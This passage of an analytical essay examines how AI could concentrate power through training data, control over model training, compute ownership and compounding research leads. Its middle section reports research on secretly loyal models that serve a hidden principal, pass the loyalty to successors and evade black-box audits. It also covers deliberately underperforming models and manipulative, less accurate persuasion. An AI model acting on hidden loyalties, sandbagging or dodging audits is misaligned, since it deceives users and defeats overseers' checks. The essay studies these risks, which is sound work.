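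### Whom the copyright rulings help

If AI companies must pay for the text they train on, only rich ones may be able to afford it. American courts have not yet settled whether they must pay. The dispute is about fair use, which allows people to use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

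Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, on different grounds. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* quotes him calling the model's creation "quintessentially transformative". But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated copies, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

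Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that its AI would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books to train AI without permission will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay for the right to do it. Authors who bring better evidence might therefore win.

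The first federal appeals court to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, so ROSS trained its tool on questions and answers that a contractor had written from thousands of headnotes (Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. It found that ROSS had copied the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw and had also harmed a growing market for headnotes as training data. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool could only find existing passages, not write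 new text. The largest such dispute, which combines lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still undecided in November.

Alsup's approach is fairly favorable to newcomers, as long as they obtain books legally. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers about 500,000 works. If a start-up could buy and scan printed copies for $20 each, the same number of books would cost it $10 million. Anthropic paid 150 times as much because it had used pirated copies, and it stayed in business, but a small company that did the same would probably have gone bankrupt.

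A general duty to buy licenses would more clearly favor the largest AI companies. In the OpenAI copyright case, the U.S. government argued that training is fair use and warned that mandatory licensing would concentrate the market among companies able to absorb the cost, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The government had other reasons to oppose licensing, since it also wants American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. The effect also depends on how publishers charge. Meta could easily pay a flat fee of $50 million a year, which a start-up could not afford, but a fee based on use would start small. The British newspaper publisher Reach has a usage-based deal with Amazon, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

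The ROSS ruling helps whoever already owns the material. Thomson Reuters could refuse to sell to a competitor, and ROSS no longer operates, so an owner has used its rights over training data to stop a rival. But these rights covered only the summaries. The court pointed out that the judgments themselves were free for anyone to use, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. A better-funded competitor could hire lawyers, or use a language model, to write new summaries from them.

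European law puts latecomers at a different disadvantage. AI companies in the European Union may copy text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. As more owners opt out, latecomers can lawfully copy less than earlier companies could.

### Why leads in data tend to shrink

Economists call data non-rival because one company's use of it leaves it intact for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, showed that society can gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, but that a firm may hoard the data it owns for fear that a competitor will use it to replace them.

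The 2022 formula also shows how quickly the returns on additional data diminish. Chinchilla, the best-known model from the study behind the formula, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The table uses the study's original constants to show what the formula predicts if the number of weights stays the same.

| Training text (tokens) | Part of the error due to limited data | Total error |
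|---|---|---|
| 0.14 trillion | 0.31 | 2.08 |
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 14 trillion | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| 140 trillion | 0.04 | 1.82 |

Each tenfold increase in text cuts the data-related part of the error by about 48%. But this part is already small for Chinchilla, so ten times as much text would lower its total error by only 4%. Much of the remaining error is the formula's floor of 1.69.

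The same formula shows that a large lead in data can still matter. A competitor with a tenth of Chinchilla's text could not match it by building a bigger model, since even unlimited weights would leave an error of 2.00. Small differences in error can also correspond to noticeable differences in what a model can do. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) has since replaced the formula's estimates with new ones from the same experiments, which give a steeper curve on which ten times the data cuts the data-related part of the error by 57%. The formula also describes only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, and does not cover practice environments or expert feedback.

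AI developers may run out of human text to train on. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of good public text exist and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Kelly disagrees that models have run out of material, because people record more of the world every year. If public text does run out, the leaders will have no more of it to add while others catch up, which should narrow any lead in this kind of data. But private data would become more valuable, because it would be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

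Companies can get more out of the text they have by rewording it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that a model answered more factual questions correctly after training on ten rewordings of a text once each (29%) than after training on the original ten times (24%). Training on AI-written text can also make models worse. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Rare facts disappeared first, and the later models eventually produced nonsense. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad output. The risk is greater when they cannot tell which web pages were written by AI.

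In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argued that whoever controlled access to web text and human feedback would have great leverage over AI companies, and they wanted a public trust to have that control. They conceded that synthetic data could weaken this leverage. One of the studies they cited found that feedback written by a model made a chatbot more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did.

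Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a more direct threat to a leader. A competitor sends the leading model many thousands of questions, records its answers and the reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce the same text. The competitor never sees the data that made the first model good. In an experiment published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1, to train a smaller model with 32 billion weights. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that instead practiced on problems by itself solved only 47%.

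OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Such terms are hard to enforce, because a company collecting training examples can look like any other heavy user and spread its questions over many accounts. Leaders can protect themselves better by hiding a model's reasoning or keeping their best model for themselves, but then they earn less from it. Epoch AI points out that followers also learn from publications and rumors, and can skip many of the expensive experiments that leaders run. Such copying keeps a follower close behind the leaders but isn't enough by itself to overtake them.

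Models can also learn without human examples when a computer can check the result. The most famous case is the chess program AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and played against itself for four hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a program that could draw on centuries of human experience, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Harari admired AlphaZero and used it to show that computers were making human chess players irrelevant. But the example counts against his claim that data will become the most important asset, because a company that owned every game of chess ever recorded would have had no advantage over AlphaZero.

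Language models can learn some subjects in a similar way. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by giving it problems and rewarding correct answers, without showing it human solutions. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. But R1-Zero had first learned language from a vast amount of human text. Chess and mathematics are also unusual in having clear right answers, whereas no program can reliably check whether a eulogy is moving or a company's ten-year plan is wise. Practice uses a lot of compute, so where it replaces human data, the advantage passes to whoever owns the most chips. That weakens the premise about data (1) but may strengthen the premise about concentrated control (2).

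### What rivals still cannot copy

The hardest data to copy is the record of how particular people and organizations behave. It includes users' corrections, hospital files, factory measurements and a company's internal messages about how to handle a late shipment. A competitor cannot download or distill most of it, and synthetic versions will lack any information missing from the model that generates them. Hao thinks such data is becoming more important because AI-written text has filled the web, and says that companies that want high-quality data now "have to get it directly from people". She reports that OpenAI is exploring devices that could record conversations and what is happening around the user.

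Much of this material doesn't belong to AI companies, however. A hospital owns its files and can sell access to several developers or to none. Foody describes businesses that train an open model on their own work so they can own the result. If this becomes common, exclusive data will be spread across thousands of organizations, each with a model that is unusually good at its own business. These organizations may become richer, but a hospital's records do little to help it build the best general-purpose AI.

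AI agents that do a company's work could change this. An agent that handles a late shipment has access to the messages, the decision and the result, and so does the AI company that runs it, if its contract allows. Today the leading AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data unless the customer agrees. If customers gave up that protection in return for lower prices, the AI company with the most agents could learn from nearly every profession. A rival could get similar records only by persuading the same customers to let its own, less experienced agents do the work.

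## How control over training shapes what AI systems obey and say

A company decides how to train its own models, even if rivals can match its data. It therefore decides whose instructions the models follow and what answers they give users. If those models ran an army or answered most people's political questions, whoever controlled their training could gain power without driving any competitors out of the market.

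### Open and secret loyalty

A developer could openly train an AI system to obey one office-holder. 80,000 Hours gives the example of military AI that is loyal to a head of state instead of the law. Legislators, judges and generals would know about such a system and could object before it entered service. If drones were trained to obey a particular president instead of whoever holds the office, they would still obey that person after a successor was elected.

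A **secret loyalty** is a hidden tendency, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this beneficiary the "principal", which could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. For instance, an AI adviser to a competition regulator might give sound advice about every merger except those involving its own developer. *AI-enabled coups* compares such systems to human spies and considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk.

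*AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that one widely used model regularly consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This would count as a secret loyalty only if somebody had caused it deliberately and kept it secret.

A secret loyalty could outlast the model that first had it, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, for example by writing code, producing training examples and grading answers. A secretly loyal model doing this work could pass on its loyalty without further effort from whoever it serves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, treats this as the earliest point at which secret loyalties could become catastrophic, and predicts that the risk will become serious within a few years. The loyalty might still weaken or change with each new model, since each would also learn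 from other material.

### Whether outsiders would notice

Outsiders usually see only a model's answers. A secretly loyal model would answer most questions normally, and testers who don't know whom it serves wouldn't know which questions would expose it. If one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, outsiders might also lack tools good enough to examine it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside tests detected nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model secretly served, and seldom succeeded even then. They also found that checks of the training data worked better, and that the loyalty held less reliably in new situations. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so the developer has the best evidence. A company would want to examine that data if it suspected a foreign agent or a rogue employee, but perhaps not if the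 model served its own chief executive.

Other experiments had mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. In another, testers who could only question models from outside failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish secret loyalties from a general political slant, which they think ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. They judged that models were not yet intelligent and independent enough to scheme for a principal across many situations, but might soon be.

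Defenders also have some advantages. The LessWrong essay estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and at most about 2,000 more counting every insider with access to training. Testers could try each name in turn, although Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that they would often miss the loyalty even when they tried the right name. A better safeguard may be for a government to give the same task to models from three companies and investigate when one disagrees, because a principal who corrupts one company's model probably won't have corrupted the others.

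### When models learn from people who learn from models

Control over training could also affect what people believe. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot whether a shrinking population is bad for a country, and it gives the most common opinion in its training text. Some of them adopt this opinion, repeat it in articles and posts, and give high ratings to answers that agree with it. The next model learns from those articles, posts and ratings, which favor the opinion even more. The opinion now seems better supported, although nobody has learned anything new about population.

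Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs that are hard to change with evidence. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the safe dose of a drug. Users collect their own evidence, tell the AI what they currently think, and get back an opinion that combines everyone's. They treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though it already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

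number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

A weight of 1 means taking another opinion as seriously as one's own. If 100 users and an AI give each other's opinions a weight of 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Opinions then return to the group with four times their original weight after each round trip and soon outweigh new evidence. With weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the returning opinions lose influence and the group finds the right answer.

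Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so even a chatbot with a hundred million users might not exceed this threshold. If the AI treated all its users together as no better informed than one person, the product would equal the weight that users give the AI, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. AI abilities that don't come from human opinions would also counteract the loop, as would fact-checking.

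Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a contested topic. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the copies were told how much to trust the authority and had no outside evidence to correct them.

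For real-world evidence, they analyzed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three updates to the models, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

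Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops happened. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing their beliefs. The loop doesn't need anyone in charge, so it could entrench an error that benefits nobody. It would help an elite only if the elite could get its own views into the loop.

### State propaganda in training data

Some governments already do this, probably without intending to. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or promoted (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of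 the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the training data.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving an open-weight model extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction.

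They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government in 75% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. They also compared answers across 37 countries that each have their own main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language were more pro-government relative to their answers in English. Other differences between countries could explain this pattern, and nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what their models were trained on. But the training experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect. Waight and colleagues also got similar results when they repeated the comparisons with newer models.

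State media probably influences AI systems most in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

These findings suggest that people who don't own an AI system can still have power over it. The Chinese government influenced American models by publishing a great deal of text for free and censoring its critics, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls. But developers can still decide what to leave out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. A developer that wanted to promote a government's views could use the same kind of filter to remove criticism of that government.

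### How persuasive the models are

A slanted answer matters more if it changes people's minds. To measure this, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

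Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Training for persuasion could matter more, as it raised the effect of one small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Using personal information such as a participant's age, politics and existing opinions added less than one point. This is some evidence against Harari's view that personal data will be decisive, although the researchers had nothing as intimate as medical records or years of private messages. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

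A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to do research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

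| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits. AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did. People who had talked to it gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence.

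If the most persuasive AI stays expensive or restricted, rich companies, campaigns and governments will benefit most. If everyone can use it, small charities and activists may be able to compete with richer opponents. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers could gain power even then, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. An AI company could let both parties in an election use its model and still refuse to help anyone who wanted to break the company up.

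### Why influence over beliefs may not last

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters might not spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But people who use an assistant every day could hear the same view hundreds of times, which these experiments did not test.

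Developers also often fail to get the behavior they want. Waight and colleagues mention that Elon Musk's company xAI admitted a change had steered its chatbot Grok toward a particular political topic, and that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones. Training can also have stranger side effects. The LessWrong essay describes models that learned from examples of insecure code and then said, in unrelated conversations, that AIs should enslave humans. Its author doubts that such accidents will prevent secret loyalties, and cites Lamerton and Roger's work as evidence that such loyalties can stay narrow. But a narrow loyalty can still fail when the principal needs it, and Lamerton and Roger list its unreliability in new situations among the limitations of their work.

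Users can switch to another chatbot if they notice a problem with the one they use. In the 2026 experiments, however, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Competing models can make a slant easier to see. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025 partly because its answers matched the Chinese government's preferences so closely, and anyone could compare them with an American model's. A government that blocked foreign models could keep its citizens from making that comparison.

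Comparing models to expose propaganda or a secret loyalty also requires several developers of similar ability. The LessWrong essay's author thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others as AI speeds up AI development. Its rivals' models might then be too weak to check its work.

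## Who controls the leading AI systems and how secure their lead is

Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so the first half of the premise about concentrated control (2) is largely true today. The second half, that nobody will catch up with them, is harder to establish. Whether anyone does depends partly on who owns the chips and data centers, because some of the companies with the best models own neither.

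### Chips and data centers

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%.

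Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that TSMC makes. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share at 83% by value in early 2026. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* reports that other estimates range from about 70% to 86%, and cites a forecast of about 81% for 2026 from the market researcher IDC.

Measuring market share by value probably overstates Nvidia's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of such estimates, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but values the chips Google designs for itself at the price Google pays its supplier. Nvidia's price includes a large profit. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion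 of data center products that quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, including $60.1 billion to the largest data center companies.

Stead and Hobbs also write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. Epoch AI, however, estimates that these three companies owned about 55% at the end of 2025. With Meta and Oracle included, the estimated share was 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

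The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of computing power for the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Company | Compute it owned | Compute its leading AI lab used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
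| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it used | 0.6 |

These numbers are rough. Google DeepMind, for example, may have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together the five leading labs used only about 30% of the world's AI compute. Companies used much of the rest to recommend posts, select advertisements or serve other cloud customers.

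OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, often from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which both have their own AI labs. A supplier could refuse to renew a contract, but it would then lose a very large customer.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), this figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap.

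### Models, customers and money

Far more companies publish open-weight models than sell access to closed ones, but the closed providers earn most of the money. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial closed providers. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, had open weights in August 2026, but closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. OpenRouter's figures leave out the many businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Worldwide, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI (Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*).

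Staying among the leaders has become expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by the five largest data center owners was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If this continues, they will depend more on lenders and investors, who could refuse to fund further growth.

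### Who decides inside the companies

Some founders control companies they own only a small part of. Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through similar shares. If Meta built the most powerful AI in the world, its other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg on what to do with it.

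OpenAI and Anthropic give some control to people other than investors. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of Anthropic's. Such arrangements may fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But it could not have kept the company together without him, because nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned within five days of his dismissal.

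In November 2026, Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its founder, Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, after the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that the board does not intend to reinstate him. Huang had no special voting shares, and Nvidia's sales were at a record high when he left. Meta's board probably could not have removed Zuckerberg in the same way, because he could have voted the directors out.

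Governments also compete with owners for control, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War showed in early 2026. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for the concentration of power through AI.

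Anthropic could say no, but the government could punish it and turn to a competitor. A company without competitors would have more bargaining power, but the government would also have a stronger reason to take it over. An AI monopoly could therefore put either its owners or a few officials in charge. Governments have other means of control, such as export rules. American rules limit which chips China can buy, and Nvidia's forecasts no longer include any sales of data center computing products to China.

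### What could make a lead grow

Rising costs keep newcomers out and could concentrate compute further. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would grow from about 15% at the end of 2025 to more than 60% within five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says a rapid rise is possible for the next few years, but argues that continued growth after that would require an economic transformation.

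However, the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI models from at most a year earlier. Rising costs at the top therefore do much more to stop competitors from matching the leading systems than to stop them from reaching any particular level of ability.

Companies can also keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. Restricting access kept a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also let Anthropic choose who could repair their software first. Competitors cannot train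 their own models on the answers of a model they have no access to, while its owner can use it for research.

Commercial rivalry can also restrict access. After SpaceX bought the parent company of the programming tool Cursor, OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026. OpenAI said it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

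The most worrying possibility is that a company uses its AI to speed up its AI research, and each improved system then speeds up the research further.

### Two companies six months apart

To see what such feedback would do, suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and capability (on some agreed scale) at first doubles every six months. The leader therefore starts out twice as capable as the follower.

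If both keep doubling every six months, the leader stays twice as capable. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before because the company's AI helps with the research, a company needs 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months to complete n doublings. The follower speeds up in the same way, but only when it reaches the same capability levels.

| Time from start | Leader's advantage with equal growth rates | Leader's advantage when growth rises with capability |
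|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 6.6 times |
| 4 years | 2 times | 96 times |

After four years, the follower is still six months behind the leader, but the leader now makes far more progress in six months. A government that could safely tolerate a rival six months ahead today might be helpless against one with the same lead in the fourth year.

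The feedback can't continue forever, since the formula gives the leader infinite capability after four and a half years. Real companies would run short of chips and electricity, and some experiments take time however clever the researcher is. Progress might also get harder. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the leader's advantage would shrink to about 1.6 times after three years.

The delay itself would grow beyond six months only if the leader did something the follower could not do later. The leader might, for instance, buy most of the available chips, persuade a government to restrict its competitors, or sabotage their work. If the follower copied published methods or distilled the leader's models, the delay would shrink. Whether a lead keeps growing therefore depends on access to chips and on secrecy, as well as on how fast AI improves itself. Stead and Hobbs add that a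 hacker or a government could take over a company's lead at once by seizing control of its systems.

### How far behind the followers are

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives some idea of how quickly followers catch up. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model was three points below the best closed one in early September 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own index between January and May 2026. The difference in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

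The gap looks larger on some other tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI estimated four to seven months from its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

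All these estimates leave out unreleased models. A follower that seems four months behind may be considerably further behind the models Anthropic or OpenAI uses internally.

Open models' lag behind closed ones has not grown steadily so far. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores to put the lag at nearly ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of the current lag, 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

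A shorter delay doesn't prove that followers are catching up in ability, as the example of the two companies shows. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than its predecessors were, but observed that AI now progresses more each month.

Leadership has also changed hands among the top companies. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta have each had the world's largest AI data center since August 2024, and the record size has doubled every seven months (Epoch AI). In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding ranking of Arena, a widely followed comparison of AI models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A company that can lose first place within months does not yet have a secure lead.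 But most of these changes were among companies that were already rich or had rich backers, and we can't infer from them what would happen once AI does most AI research.

### Why a downloadable model may not spread power

Anyone may copy Kimi K3's weights, but few people can run them. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive, but the setup Mozilla lists for running them has at least 64 AI chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below it.

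Owning more chips would be an advantage even if everyone had the same model. Suppose one installation of an open-weight AGI needs 64 H100s. A university with 640 could run ten installations, while Google's compute at the end of 2025 would be enough for about 78,000. Google could assign its copies to research, law and engineering at once, while the university would have to choose among them. Smaller organizations could rent chips, but mostly from the same few cloud companies.

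Open weights still take some power away from the leading companies. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it or secretly change whom it serves, and its users can compare its answers with those of closed models. But these users depend on somebody publishing the next model. Most of the popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could keep future models closed, either by choice or because their government makes them.

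Most developers also get open models from a single website, Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million of them. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every developer and not require Nvidia's chips. Two months later he left the company, so his successors will decide how to keep that promise. The purchase still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face*.

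### Five companies or one elite

The owners of five companies can be an elite only if they can act together to get what they want despite most other people's resistance. They already share some interests. For example, all of them would probably oppose a heavy tax on AI profits. Their businesses are also closely connected, since Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and rent it compute, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI.

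The companies oppose each other on other questions. If a government wanted to break up Google, several of its competitors might help. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX enough to leave its models in Cursor. OpenAI also took the contract during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Voters and officials can use these divisions, for example by buying from whichever company accepts their conditions.

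Those divisions may not last. The companies could agree to share the market, or one could get far enough ahead to ignore the rest. A government could also take control of them all, and then their rivalry would no longer protect anyone outside the group.

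## How automation could turn ownership into inherited wealth

Most rich families in the past have dropped out of the elite within a few generations, and the families of AI company owners could too, even if the owners become enormously rich. According to the premise about inheritance (3), automation would change this pattern, because income would go to whoever owned the machines and later to their heirs. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, make the best-known case for this view in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

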